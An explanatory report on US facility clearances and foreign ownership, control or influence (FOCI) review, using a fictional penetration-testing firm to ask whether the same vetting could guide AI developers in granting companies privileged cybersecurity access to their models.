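# Facility clearances and foreign ownership rules as a model for vetting companies that want privileged AI access

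## What it means to clear a company

In the United States, a private company that needs classified information for its work must first obtain a facility clearance, an official finding that the company may have access to such information. Officials examine who owns and runs the company, in addition to checking the backgrounds of individual employees. Facility clearances are part of the National Industrial Security Program (NISP), the government programme under which private companies handle classified information. AI developers now face a similar decision in some respects. They have to choose which companies may use models that help with cybersecurity work more freely than the public versions do, and decide how much it matters who owns and runs those companies.

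### Why the government vets the company as well as its staff

A background check on an engineer gives officials almost no information about the firm, which has most of the power. The firm signs the contract with the agency, receives the material, and runs the computers that hold the work. It decides who works on the project and can dismiss a security officer who causes it trouble. It also answers to its owners, who can replace the directors and, through them, almost everyone else.

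Secrets can leave a company even when all its employees are loyal. Suppose an engineer with a spotless record saves a file to the shared drive her employer told her to use, and the drive's administrators work for a foreign parent company. The parent company can now read the file, and a more careful investigation of the engineer would not have prevented that.

The record of violations gives some support to this way of thinking. *Industrial Security* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, reports that most security violations at cleared companies involve data spills, in which classified information ends up on an unclassified system. Spills are often careless mistakes, and a company's procedures and networks do a lot to make such mistakes more or less likely. The audit also lists the ways foreign entities try to get secrets from industry. They use insiders, cyberattacks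 and the exploitation of business relationships, and checks on individual employees do little against the last two.

Vetting the company also lets officials withdraw the company's own clearance, whereas taking away one careless employee's clearance would not change the employer's habits. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which clears and inspects most of the companies in the programme, can invalidate a facility clearance when a company falls out of compliance in a way that puts classified information at risk. The company then cannot receive new classified contracts or material until it corrects the fault. If it will not or cannot, DCSA can revoke the clearance.

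### Classified information and the two kinds of clearance

US officials classify information at three levels, according to the harm that unauthorized disclosure could do to national security. The levels are Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020) sets out these definitions in the regulation that cleared companies must follow, called the NISPOM rule here.

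Cutting across the levels is proscribed information, a term that matters mainly to companies with foreign owners, because they can meet extra obstacles when they need it. It takes in everything Top Secret and four special categories:

- communications security material, which protects government telecommunications and includes cryptographic keys;
- Restricted Data, which concerns nuclear weapons and nuclear material;
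- sensitive compartmented information, which concerns intelligence sources and methods;
- information in special access programmes, which have tighter controls than the classification level alone would bring.

A document can be merely Secret and still fall into one of the four. Some of these categories also have an owner inside the government. Under ISOO's *32 CFR Part 2004 National Industrial Security Directive* (2018), the National Security Agency controls communications security material, the Department of Energy controls Restricted Data, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence controls sensitive compartmented information. (ISOO is the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that oversees the NISP.)

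Under the NISPOM rule, a facility clearance is a finding that, from a security viewpoint, an organization is eligible for access to classified information at a certain level and all lower levels. A personal clearance is the corresponding finding about an individual. The regulation's general term for the finding about an organization is a favorable entity eligibility determination, which is more accurate than "facility clearance" because the finding concerns an organization and not a building. Under ISOO's directive, the clearance does not authorize a company to store classified material. Storage requires a separate approval, which many companies never need. DCSA officials told GAO that roughly 8,000 cleared facilities are "access elsewhere" sites, whose staff work with classified material only at government premises or at another contractor's.

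A company's clearance and an employee's clearance cannot substitute for each other. To read a Secret document, an employee needs a favorable finding of his own, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and need-to-know, which means that someone who already holds the information has judged that he requires it for the contract. His employer must also hold a facility clearance at Secret or above. A new firm whose founders all held Top Secret clearances in their previous jobs cannot start on a Secret contract until the firm itself has been cleared. Once it has, each employee must still meet the individual requirements before seeing classified information.

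A company's clearance depends on the eligibility of its key management personnel. These senior people include the senior management official, who has ultimate authority over the company's operations, the facility security officer and the official in charge of the insider threat programme. The group also includes anyone else in the company who holds a majority of its stock, or who has direct or indirect authority to influence its management or its classified work. The definition is presumably broad on purpose, because someone without a security title can still influence the company's decisions.

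DCSA spends much more on vetting people than on overseeing companies. GAO put the agency's spending on personnel vetting at about $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion a year. Its spending on industrial security, which covers companies, ranged from $102.8 million to $163.2 million a year between fiscal years 2021 and 2025. Much of the gap must come from the number of people who need investigating. At a public meeting in March 2026, recorded in ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026), the director of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which reviews contested cases, said that 98% of applications and reinvestigations for personal clearances end favorably. That rate doesn't necessarily show leniency, because employers have reason not to put forward people they expect to fail.

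### Where the programme came from and who runs it

Until the 1990s each agency made its own rules for contractors. According to the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the notice that turned the manual into a regulation, an estimated 21 agencies imposed differing requirements for protecting information classified at the same level. A company with two customers might need a different type of safe for each one's documents. The extra cost raised the price of what the government bought. In April 1990 President George H. W. Bush directed the National Security Council to explore a single programme, and Executive Order 12829 of 6 January 1993 established the National Industrial Security Program (NISP).

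An operating manual sets out companies' detailed duties. The Department of Defense published it as a regulation, known as the NISPOM rule, in December 2020. The rule took effect on 24 February 2021, and contractors had six months from that date to carry out most of its provisions. It may soon change, because industry representatives at the March 2026 meeting introduced an effort to modernize the programme, called "NISP 2.0", and expected to deliver recommendations to the government within about four months. The Department of Defense is now called the Department of War, though the regulation still uses the old name.

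Five cognizant security agencies (CSAs) can decide whether a company is eligible: the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security. Which one a company deals with depends on whose classified information it needs. Most companies fall under the Department of Defense, which has delegated the work to DCSA. DCSA also serves 35 other government agencies by agreement, and it covers an estimated 90 to 95% of the government's classified contracts. According to its fact sheet *Industrial Security (IS)* (2025), its remit includes the facilities, people and computer systems that process classified information.

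The contracting agency, DCSA and the company divide the work of protecting classified information. When an agency, such as an Air Force office, has work that requires access to Secret information, it picks a company and asks DCSA whether that company is already cleared. If it isn't, the office must sponsor it, which means asking DCSA to process the company because the government has a real need for it to see the information. A cleared company can sponsor a subcontractor in the same way. DCSA then examines the company, including any foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) over it, and decides whether to clear it. The company signs a security agreement, which either side can end on 30 days' notice, promising to follow the NISPOM rule and accept inspections. The contracting agency attaches a specification to the contract that identifies which information is classified and what protection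 it needs. After that, the company protects the information day to day, and DCSA returns to check.

Before a company can get a facility clearance, someone in government, or a contractor already doing classified work for the government, must want to give that particular company access to classified information. A company cannot get a clearance in advance to show customers or investors as proof of good character.

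GAO reports that DCSA oversaw 12,519 cleared facilities in fiscal year 2023, and cites a November 2024 agency overview that put the number at more than 12,500. The total has hardly changed since 2020, when a Department of Defense notice gave it as approximately 12,500. There are fewer cleared companies than facilities, because headquarters, subsidiaries and branch offices can each count as a facility. An undated page on the agency's website, DCSA's *Industrial Security*, gives the number of cleared companies as about 10,000. Some are among the largest firms in the country, and others consist of one person with one classified contract.

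### The AI customer

Developers build AI models to refuse certain requests. This is difficult in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. Both want to find the flaw in a program, and both may want working code that exploits it, the attacker to get in and the defender to show a sceptical manager that someone else could. If a model refuses both, it is much less useful to people who test the networks of banks and hospitals for a living. Answering both gives criminals the same help. One response is privileged AI security access, which is permission to use an AI model, or a version of it, that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests than the public one. Several developers now offer some form of this to customers they have vetted.

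The customer is usually a company (a "customer firm" below), for ordinary commercial reasons. Security testers mostly work for firms. Clients hire the firm, which signs the developer's contract, pays the bill and hands out the accounts. This puts the developer in roughly the same position as the Air Force office. It can verify the identities of the ten people who will use the model without knowing who gives them orders, who else can read what the model produces for them, or who might buy the firm next year. Government officials have been asking such questions about contractors for decades. They use forms to get the answers, and agreements that limit what a foreign owner can do without excluding the company from classified work.

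It is harder to say whether any of this would work for AI customers. One reason for doubt is that a facility clearance exists to stop information from reaching the wrong people, while a developer that grants privileged access must also worry about what authorized users do with the model. A firm could guard every password and output perfectly and still use the model to break into computers without permission. Knowing who controls a firm helps with this second risk only to the extent that control affects the firm's conduct, which it sometimes does. A security company owned by a foreign intelligence service, for example, would pose both risks.

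Firm A, a fictional US company with 60 people, illustrates the difficulty. It does penetration testing, which means clients pay it to break into their systems and report the weaknesses it finds. A US holding company owns 55% of Firm A, and a foreign investment group owns 60% of the holding company. A venture fund that does not disclose its investors owns another 8% of Firm A. A government agency would like to give Firm A some classified work, and Firm A also wants privileged AI security access from a developer.

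The foreign group owns 60% of the holding company, which owns 55% of Firm A, so the group's economic interest in Firm A is a 33% minority stake. But if each share carries one vote, the group can outvote all the other shareholders of the holding company, and the holding company can outvote all the other shareholders of Firm A, so the foreign group can decide votes at both companies. The NISPOM rule defines a parent as an entity that owns at least a majority of another's voting securities. Under that definition, Firm A has a US parent, which itself has a foreign parent.

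A check on the 60 employees could find that every one is a US citizen with a clean record and still miss all this. A quick look at Firm A's shareholder list would miss it too, because the largest shareholder listed is a US company. The venture fund is a smaller concern, since its 8% stake cannot control Firm A by votes alone. But Firm A's managers may not know whose money is in the fund, and a form can collect only what they know.

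## How a company gets a facility clearance

Firm A cannot start the process itself, because an agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor it. The NISPOM rule sets out this requirement in its section on clearing companies, which eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* reproduces as it stood in July 2026. (eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations.)

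DCSA interprets "need" narrowly. The company's employees must need access to information classified at the level the sponsor has requested. A contract that calls only for background checks on staff, or for entry to restricted buildings, does not qualify, according to DCSA's *Facility Clearance (FCL) Orientation Handbook* (2021), its guide for companies new to the programme.

A sponsor can act as early as the bidding stage if bidders must see classified material to compete. Under ISOO's directive, an agency can also award the contract first, but the company may not begin the classified parts until its clearance is granted. If DCSA cannot finish in time for that contract and the company did not cause the delay, the agency can ask DCSA to continue so that the company qualifies for future work. If no classified contract follows, the clearance lapses.

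Firm A passes this step because an agency wants to give it classified work. Wanting a less restricted AI model would not have been enough. Even an AI developer that was a cleared contractor could sponsor Firm A only for access to classified information, and a model that refuses fewer requests is not ordinarily classified.

### The conditions

A sponsored company must satisfy the following conditions, and must go on satisfying them for as long as it holds the clearance:

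- a need for classified information to meet a legitimate requirement of the US government or a foreign one;
- legal existence under US federal, state or territorial law, or under the law of a recognised tribe, and a location in the United States or its territories;
- a record of integrity and lawful conduct in business;
- a senior management official, a facility security officer and an insider threat official who hold personal clearances and whom the government has not barred from its contracts;
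- foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) that is not so great that a clearance would be inconsistent with the national interest;
- enough cleared employees to carry out the rule's requirements;
- no unacceptable risk to national security interests.

The company must also meet any requirements specific to the kind of information involved. Some conditions on the list are easy to check, such as whether a company exists under Delaware law. But the rule lets the cognizant security agency decide how much FOCI and how much risk are acceptable, and the section gives no percentage or score for either. A company can therefore meet every measurable condition and still not qualify for a clearance.

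Firm A is a US company located in the United States, so it meets the second condition. Its business record deserves a closer look than most, because a penetration test that went beyond what the client authorized could be a crime. The rule does not specify how much misconduct disqualifies a company.

### The company's papers

Once DCSA accepts the sponsorship, it sends the company a welcome email and gives it 20 days to upload documents, which vary by type of business. A privately held corporation sends its articles of incorporation, by-laws, stock ledger, board meeting minutes and legal organization chart. A public corporation adds its latest filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and a limited liability company sends the operating agreement that divides authority among its owners and managers.

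DCSA uses the company's document package to establish who owns the company and who can make decisions for it. The stock ledger must account for every share, including unissued shares. The ownership chart must run from the company up to its ultimate parents, including foreign ones, and show the percentage each owns. The package also contains a list of key management personnel (KMP), proof of citizenship for those who need clearances, the signed security agreement, and SF 328, the form on which the company declares its foreign interests.

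A company's documents don't always show who runs it. DCSA describes a limited liability company whose sole owner is another organization and which has never appointed a manager. The owning organization is then the manager by default, although someone else may run the business day to day. DCSA acknowledges in its handbook that it can be extremely difficult to tell whether such companies qualify. Usually the problem is that nobody thought about the operating agreement when the company was small.

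An archived DCSA page, *Companies in Mitigation Process*, describes an initial check of the package for accuracy and completeness before it goes to headquarters. DCSA's more recent *FCL and FOCI Briefing* (2025) says the first review is meant to check completeness and identify risk. An industrial security representative, the DCSA employee assigned to the company, also visits for an orientation meeting to check the managers' citizenship papers and discuss the security programme the company will have to run.

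Firm A's ledger lists the US holding company and the venture fund. Its organization chart must also show the companies above the holding company, so the foreign investment group appears in the first package. The fund's investors may not appear at all, because the chart traces parent companies and the fund, with an 8% stake, is not a parent.

### Clearing managers or excluding them

Three officials must always hold personal clearances at the level of the company's own. eCFR's *Procedures*, which reproduces the rule's section on companies' general duties, sets out what each one does:

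- The senior management official appoints the other two in writing, stays fully informed about the company's classified work, and cannot pass accountability for the facility's operations down to a subordinate.
- The facility security officer directs the security measures.
- The insider threat official runs the programme for detecting employees who might misuse their access.

One person can hold more than one of these posts, which helps small firms. DCSA determines who the senior management official is from the company's governing documents, which makes it harder for the company to put forward a presentable figurehead while someone else runs the business.

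The list of key management personnel also includes the company's other directors and officers. DCSA can require each of them to have a clearance or let the company exclude them from classified information. At a corporation, the chairman of the board must have a clearance, and the chief executive and president normally need one too. The company can usually exclude the other directors, the secretary, the treasurer and the vice presidents. The company proposes whom to exclude, and DCSA's representative decides.

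To exclude someone, the board passes a formal resolution with fixed wording and sends DCSA a copy. The resolution first declares that the person does not need classified information, will not receive it, and can be "effectively and formally excluded" from it. It then declares that the person does not hold a position from which they could harm the company's policies or practices on classified contracts. The second declaration is harder to make truthfully, because a finance director who never opens a classified file could still cut the security officer's budget. A board can also exclude someone from a higher level only, for example by keeping a director with a Secret clearance out of Top Secret work.

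A resolution puts the company's commitment on record but does not enforce it, so its value depends on the company keeping its word and on inspectors noticing if it doesn't.

The rule is less strict when managers change at a company that already has a clearance. The board can temporarily exclude a new senior management official while his investigation is under way, as long as an employee cleared at the company's level can carry out his security duties in the meantime. The rule doesn't allow this for the security officer or the insider threat official, so a company that loses either one needs a replacement who already holds a clearance.

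Suppose that Firm A's chief executive and chairman are US citizens with nothing troubling in their backgrounds, and that one cleared employee serves as both security officer and insider threat official. These posts then pose no problem, but the board does. The holding company has enough votes to elect directors of its choosing, and a majority of directors can change the firm's policies. Excluding these directors one at a time would be unconvincing, because the second declaration would be true of each director individually but false of them as a group.

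### Parents and subsidiaries

DCSA considers a parent company and its subsidiary separately. By default, the parent needs a clearance at least as high as the subsidiary's, because it can give the subsidiary orders. If the subsidiary will do all the classified work, however, DCSA can exclude the parent instead, much as it excludes an individual director. Under ISOO's directive, DCSA must still consider everything relevant to whether the subsidiary's access would pose an unacceptable risk. The parent and subsidiary both need clearances to share classified information with each other.

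Excluding a parent requires two board resolutions. The parent's board declares that the parent and its officers will not have access to the subsidiary's classified information, and that the subsidiary has full authority to act independently in all matters related to its classified contracts. The subsidiary's board then acknowledges the exclusion. In a longer chain of ownership, the highest parent collects the organization charts, lists of managers and business records of all the companies in between and passes them to the company seeking the clearance. It also agrees to report any changes in the chain that could affect the subsidiary's eligibility.

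According to Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, a law firm's guide for companies, some businesses create a subsidiary that does only US government work and design it around the restrictions that come with classified work. The rest of the group can then deal with foreign customers and investors with less disruption, although the subsidiary still has to explain who owns it.

A branch office belongs to the same legal entity as the head office, so it usually needs no clearance of its own unless it will store classified material. A joint venture can hold a clearance only if the partners have formed a legal entity, because a contract alone does not create an organization that can employ a security officer.

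### Where Firm A stops

Firm A has two companies above it, the US holding company and the foreign investment group. The group cannot obtain a facility clearance because it is not organized under US law. The holding company could in principle be a candidate, but the foreign group controls it. The remaining option is to exclude both companies, and both may be willing to sign the exclusion resolutions.

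Those resolutions may well be enough for an ordinary American parent that has no use for classified information. They are a poor fit for Firm A's owners. The parent's resolution gives Firm A's management authority to act independently, but the foreign group, voting through the holding company, could replace the directors who oversee that management. DCSA therefore has to decide separately whether Firm A is under FOCI, and given this ownership, DCSA would almost certainly find that it is.

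Under ISOO's directive, that finding makes Firm A ineligible for the time being. The firm and DCSA can then negotiate measures to limit the foreign group's influence. DCSA cannot grant the clearance until adequate measures are in place, even if every document is in order and every manager passes vetting. If no measures would be adequate, DCSA refuses the clearance, and that decision is final.

The timing of a foreign purchase also matters. Suppose Firm A had obtained its clearance under its founders and the foreign group had bought the holding company afterwards. DCSA could have left the clearance in force during the negotiations, provided that the firm negotiated in good faith and nothing indicated a danger to classified information. The government would then temporarily accept a risk from an existing contractor that it would refuse from a new applicant with the same ownership. There is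 a practical case for this, since an abrupt cut-off would interrupt work the government relies on.

### Interim and limited clearances

A company can sometimes start work under an interim clearance, which the cognizant security agency may grant at its discretion while the full investigations continue. DCSA requires that the company have no unmitigated FOCI, that its key managers hold at least interim personal clearances, and that the orientation meeting has taken place. It withdraws the interim clearance if the company cannot or will not meet the requirements for the final one. Firm A has unmitigated FOCI, so it cannot start work under an interim clearance while it negotiates how to mitigate it.

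A limited clearance covers a single, narrowly defined contract or circumstance, and only the classified information of the agency that asked for it. The agency must explain why it has a compelling need, give its reasons for limiting the clearance, and formally accept the risk. The limits apply to all the company's employees, whatever their citizenship. DCSA confirms the clearance only to the agency that requested it, and ends it when the need ends. This version is for problems other than foreign ownership, and the company must still meet all the usual requirements, so it does not help Firm A either. (The rule provides a separate limited clearance for some foreign-owned companies.)

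### Using and losing a clearance

DCSA grants the final clearance once all the essential managers have final clearances and no unresolved change at the company could affect the outcome. A company needs separate approval to store classified material, which depends on whether the government requires the company to store it and whether DCSA judges that the company can protect it.

The company may not use its clearance for advertising or promotion, except that it can advertise jobs that require personal clearances. The rule's section on clearances does not define promotion, which leaves unclear whether a cleared security firm that mentions its status when applying to an AI developer is promoting itself or answering a legitimate question.

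A clearance has no expiry date, but it can end through administrative termination or revocation. DCSA terminates a clearance, after consulting the agencies concerned, when the company no longer needs classified information or asks for termination itself. Even a company with an excellent security record will lose its clearance this way if its classified contracts run out. Revocation is for a company that cannot or will not follow the rule. In both cases, the company must return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed.

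Invalidation suspends a company's clearance without ending it. During the suspension, the company cannot bid for new classified contracts, but it may continue existing ones if the contracting agency agrees. The government can therefore press the company to correct a fault without halting projects that depend on its work.

### What the process tests

DCSA examines the company's legal existence, its owners, the backgrounds of a few senior people and its reason for needing access. Much of the evidence comes from the company itself. DCSA checks some of it against outside records, such as state business registers, but a company with carefully drafted by-laws can still operate quite differently from what they describe.

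The process shows less about how well the company will protect secrets. The representative discusses the security programme at the orientation meeting, but under DCSA's handbook the first brief assessment of the company's compliance comes 120 days after the clearance. Only companies that will store classified material or process it on their own computers must first show that they can do so safely.

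Technical competence is not a condition for a clearance. The agency that awards the contract has to judge whether a company can do the work, and DCSA does not repeat that judgment. In Firm A's case, DCSA would not ask whether the testers are skilled, whether they attack only the systems a client has authorized, or what they do with the exploits they write. A mediocre competitor owned entirely by its American founders could have its clearance while Firm A was still negotiating over its shareholders.

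## How foreign ownership, control or influence is detected

Before DCSA can clear Firm A, it has to decide whether the firm is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), and how much that matters. A foreign shareholder does not disqualify a company. Under the NISPOM rule, the government intends to allow foreign investment where it is consistent with national security, and DCSA has to find the cases where a foreign party could use its position to reach classified information.

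### The definition

The rule counts a company as under FOCI if a foreign interest has enough power over how the company is run that it could expose classified information to unauthorized people or damage the company's work on a classified contract. DCSA does not have to show that the foreign interest has used this power or intends to.

A companion paragraph covers a foreign government that exercises such power or could do so in future, for example through shares, contracts or a say in who sits on the board. The Code of Federal Regulations has neither "and" nor "or" between the two paragraphs. If both had to apply, a private foreign investor might fall outside the definition unless its government could act through it. Reading either one as sufficient makes more sense, because the rule elsewhere treats government ownership as only one of several factors to weigh.

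Ownership, control and influence often go together, but each can exist without the others. A foreign pension fund that holds 6% of a company's shares and never votes has only ownership. A foreign founder who has sold all his shares but kept a contractual right to appoint three of the five directors has control without ownership. A foreign customer that provides a third of the company's revenue has influence without ownership or control, because managers will think hard before refusing its requests.

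### The questions on SF 328

DCSA's evidence starts with SF 328, the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025). The form asks nine yes-or-no questions, and the company must document every yes. The current edition dates from February 2026, according to the General Services Administration's listing, *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2026). That edition's questions and thresholds, as described in Jones's *FOCI and the SF-328*, match those of the May 2025 edition, which made the larger changes.

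| Question | What the company must disclose | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foreign persons who own part of it, directly or indirectly | 5% of any class of shares or other interest |
| 2 | Its own stakes in foreign businesses | 10% |
| 3 | Foreign persons on its governing body or in management | Any |
| 4 | Foreign persons with power over appointments or decisions | Any, even if they have never used it |
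| 5 | Contracts, grants, side letters and other arrangements with foreign persons | Any |
| 6 | Debts and other obligations to foreign persons | Any |
| 7 | Revenue or net income from foreign persons in the last fiscal year | 5% from one source, or 15% from all combined |
| 8 | Managers who also work for, advise or represent foreign persons | Any |
| 9 | Any other sign that a foreign person could influence the company in a way that endangers government information or contracts | Any |

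The 5% ownership threshold also appears in the November 2018 edition. The threshold for combined foreign revenue fell from 30% to 15% in 2025, according to ClearanceJobs, a news site for cleared workers. A company that earns a fifth of its revenue from many small foreign customers must now answer yes where it could previously answer no. The 2025 edition also added a separate disclosure statement for managers with foreign positions. *Dealmakers on Notice*, the law firm Dechert's advice to investors, notes that the longer instructions put in writing expectations that DCSA's reviewers had often conveyed only through rounds of questions.

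Question 5 probably takes the most work to answer. It has no minimum value, and the instructions mention banks, suppliers, resellers, visa sponsorships and cultural exchanges. Companies with many small commercial arrangements can summarize them by country, but they must identify every foreign supplier whose products or services they use in government contracts. They don't have to ask each customer whether it is foreign, but they must make reasonable efforts to know whom they deal with.

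The Department of Defense estimates that the form takes 100 minutes on average to complete. At the March 2026 meeting of the programme's advisory committee, an industry representative complained that the question on foreign agreements alone takes months of internal coordination. (It is listed as question 11 in the minutes but is question 5 on the form.) Both figures could be right, because the average includes companies with nothing to declare, while a large company may have foreign agreements in every department.

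The signer must sign in front of a witness and certify that the answers are true to the best of their knowledge. Knowingly making a false statement is a crime. A company that omits an owner it has never heard of commits no crime, but it can still lose the clearance because its answer was incomplete.

### Following Firm A's owners up the chain

The foreign group owns 60% of the holding company, which owns 55% of Firm A, so the group's economic interest in Firm A is 33% (0.60 × 0.55). If both companies paid out all their profits, the group would receive 33 cents of every dollar Firm A earned. Its voting power is larger because it can choose the holding company's directors, who cast that company's entire 55% of Firm A's votes as a block. The group therefore controls 55% of the votes with a 33% economic interest.

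The gap between an investor's economic interest and its control widens with every layer of ownership. An investor that held 51% at each of five levels would have an economic interest of about 3.5% in the company at the bottom, which is below the 5% line on SF 328, but it would still control that company.

SF 328 defines "foreign person" to include any entity that a foreign person controls or could control. Firm A's holding company is therefore a foreign person for the purposes of the form, even though it is incorporated in the United States, and Firm A must report the holding company's 55% stake under question 1. Firm A must also report any loan from the holding company under question 6 and any service agreement with it under question 5. It must answer yes to question 4 because the group has the power to control the election of its directors, even if the group has never interfered.

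A definition based on nationality alone would work less well. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines a "foreign interest" in its instructions as a foreign government or its representative, a business organized under foreign law, or a person who is not a US citizen or national. The holding company is none of these, so an official using that definition would find the foreign group only by continuing up the ownership chain.

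### What the venture fund hides

The fund's 8% stake exceeds the 5% threshold, but Firm A has to report it under question 1 only if a foreign person is behind it. According to Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025), in *DCSA Releases Updated Standard Form 328, Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests*, a company must show the whole ownership and control structure of any holder of 5% or more. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs reads the requirement the same way but says the form is not fully clear about it. Firm A's investors may therefore have to disclose more on SF 328 than on the ownership chart in its first package of documents.

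In a venture fund, limited partners usually provide most of the money, while a general partner chooses the investments and votes the fund's shares. A foreign limited partner with 40% of this fund would indirectly own 3.2% of Firm A (0.40 × 0.08) and would need 62.5% of the fund to reach 5%. A foreign general partner who put in 2% of the money would indirectly own only 0.16% of Firm A but would vote the fund's entire 8% stake. The form's instructions require companies to report both the ownership structure and the control structure when the two are separate.

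Firm A also has to combine the interests of affiliated foreign holders, and of holders from the same country, when together they reach 5%. This matters if the investment group has put money into the fund. Suppose Firm A's by-laws required 60% of the votes to approve a merger. The holding company could not approve one alone, but with the fund's 8% it would have 63%. Even if its votes made no difference, a fund might have negotiated a board observer's seat or regular briefings on the firm's tools, through which one of its investors could learn a good deal.

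DCSA traces such arrangements mainly through documents the company must supply, such as shareholder agreements and a table of shareholders and their stakes. For a trust, the company must name the beneficiaries, the trustees and whoever created it. If shares are registered in the name of a broker or other nominee, the company must identify any foreign institutional investor that holds 5% or more of the voting securities through that nominee. It must also report whether any such investor has tried to influence appointments or strategy, even unsuccessfully.

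Ownership is easiest to trace at public companies, whose investors must generally file a disclosure with the Securities and Exchange Commission when they acquire more than 5% of a class of shares. A private firm such as Firm A usually has no such filings to check. It depends on the fund's manager to name its investors, and the manager may have promised them confidentiality. One of those investors may be another fund whose manager has made the same promise.

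A side letter between the fund and one of its investors is harder still to find. Question 5 covers Firm A's own side letters, but Firm A is not a party to this one and may not know it exists. Layers of passive investment can also reduce a foreign investor's interest to below the reporting threshold. A foreign investor with half of a fund that holds 40% of Firm A's venture fund would have a 1.6% economic interest in Firm A. That may be harmless unless the investor has some other influence over the people who vote the shares.

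The company's answers do not bind DCSA, which can consider other information. It treats a form that lacks required details as incomplete, so a fund that refuses to name its investors could delay Firm A's clearance. Firm A might then have to persuade the fund to name them or sell its stake. In June 2026 the Department of Defense proposed a rule that would require defence contractors to provide contact details for each beneficial owner, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Defense contractors must disclose thy owner* (2026). These details would presumably make it easier for officials to question owners directly, if the company knows who they are.

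### Eight factors, weighed together

A yes on SF 328 leads to a judgment by DCSA in three parts: whether the company is under FOCI, how much risk that creates, and what measures would make the risk acceptable. DCSA considers eight factors together. They can concern the company, the foreign interest or the foreign interest's government:

- any record of economic or government espionage against US targets;
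- any enforcement action for transferring technology without authorization;
- the record of compliance with US laws, regulations and contracts;
- the type and sensitivity of the information the company would see;
- the source, nature and extent of the FOCI, including whether foreign interests hold a majority or a minority at each level of parent company;
- any security or information exchange agreements with the foreign country;
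- whether a foreign government owns or controls any part of the company, directly or indirectly;
- anything else that shows foreign interests could control or influence the company.

The rule does not assign weights to its factors. Two versions of Firm A could report the same percentages on SF 328 and be treated differently. In one, the investment group is privately owned and comes from a country that has a security agreement with the United States and no notable record of spying on it. In the other, the group is the investment arm of a government whose intelligence services regularly target American companies. Firm A can improve its own compliance record, but it cannot change how its owner's government behaves.

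This flexibility makes decisions less predictable. At the March 2026 meeting, a DCSA official acknowledged industry's list of regional inconsistencies. She said the agency was trying to make its process consistent while allowing different outcomes where the risks differ. That is a reasonable aim, but a company that receives an unfavourable decision may find it hard to tell whether the cause was its risks or the office that handled its case. The rule does require DCSA to tell companies how they can dispute a FOCI finding.

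### When a foreign buyer appears

A company with a clearance must notify DCSA when it begins negotiating a merger, acquisition or takeover by a foreign interest. It must identify the prospective investor, describe the type of transaction, such as a share or asset purchase, and include a plan for limiting the foreign influence. It must also send copies of the purchase, loan and shareholder agreements.

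Early notice gives DCSA time to decide on protective measures before the new owner has any rights. If DCSA learned of the deal only at closing, it would have to suspend the clearance immediately or accept a risk it had not assessed. The rule's section on FOCI does not define when negotiations begin, so a company has to judge whether an exploratory conversation counts.

The wording fits a sale of the cleared company itself better than a sale further up the ownership chain. If a foreign group wanted to buy Firm A's holding company, it would negotiate with the holding company's shareholders, and Firm A's managers might hear about it late. DCSA would then rely on the highest parent's promise to report changes in the chain.

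Companies must also submit a new SF 328 when their answers change significantly. Industry representatives said at the March 2026 meeting that the 30-day limit for reporting significant FOCI changes is too short to gather the details. They proposed that companies alert their DCSA representative by email while they gather them.

### Fixed 50% tests

Other parts of US law use a numerical threshold where DCSA uses judgment. The best-known is the 50% rule of the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which extends sanctions to a company if sanctioned parties together own at least half of it, even if the company itself is not on the sanctions list. The Justice Department's data security rule, which took effect in April 2025, uses a 50% ownership test to decide which foreign companies with owners from countries such as China and Russia have restricted access to bulk sensitive data about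 Americans. Among private companies, Anthropic applies a majority-ownership test to its customers.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted a similar test for exports, the Affiliates Rule, in September 2025. It extends export restrictions to foreign companies in which certain listed parties own 50% or more. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* explains that the stakes are added together, so 30% held by one listed party and 20% held by another are enough. The rule counts only ownership, so a listed party that controls a company through board seats or management rights but owns less than half does not automatically bring it under the restrictions.

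The Affiliates Rule is not in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it for one year, until 9 November 2026, after a trade agreement with China. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that, on the day the suspension was due to end, the bureau extended it through 10 January 2027. The bureau has not repealed or changed the rule, so the restrictions will return after 10 January unless it acts again. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that the new date matches the extension of the trade truce, under which China suspended its own restrictions on rare earth exports.

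Even if the foreign group behind Firm A were on the Commerce Department's list and the Affiliates Rule were in force, the rule would not apply to Firm A, because it covers only foreign companies. If Firm A and its holding company were both foreign, the rule would cover the holding company because the group owns 60% of it, and Firm A because the covered holding company owns 55% of it. Firm A would be covered even though the group's indirect stake is only 33%, because this kind of test looks for a majority at each level of ownership and does not multiply the percentages.

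The two approaches can give different results when the group owns slightly less than half of the holding company. If it owned 49% and the rest belonged to thousands of small shareholders, few of whom voted, it could probably choose the directors. DCSA could then find FOCI even though the fixed test would find nothing. The fixed test also ignores foreign owners who are not on a list or from a named country, however much power they have, whereas DCSA has to consider any foreign interest.

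A fixed test is much easier for a private company to apply. An exporter has no authority to demand a customer's by-laws, and it may have thousands of customers. With a percentage and a list, it can reach the same answer as its competitors without judging how a foreign government might behave. But a simple test is also easier to avoid, since an owner can sell 2% of a company and keep his influence.

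Both approaches depend on knowing who the owners are. Under the Affiliates Rule, an exporter who knows that a listed party owns part of a foreign customer, but not how much, must find out the size of the stake or apply for a licence, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). An exporter who doesn't know who the investors are may never reach that step. DCSA is in a stronger position with Firm A's venture fund because it can withhold the clearance until it has an answer.

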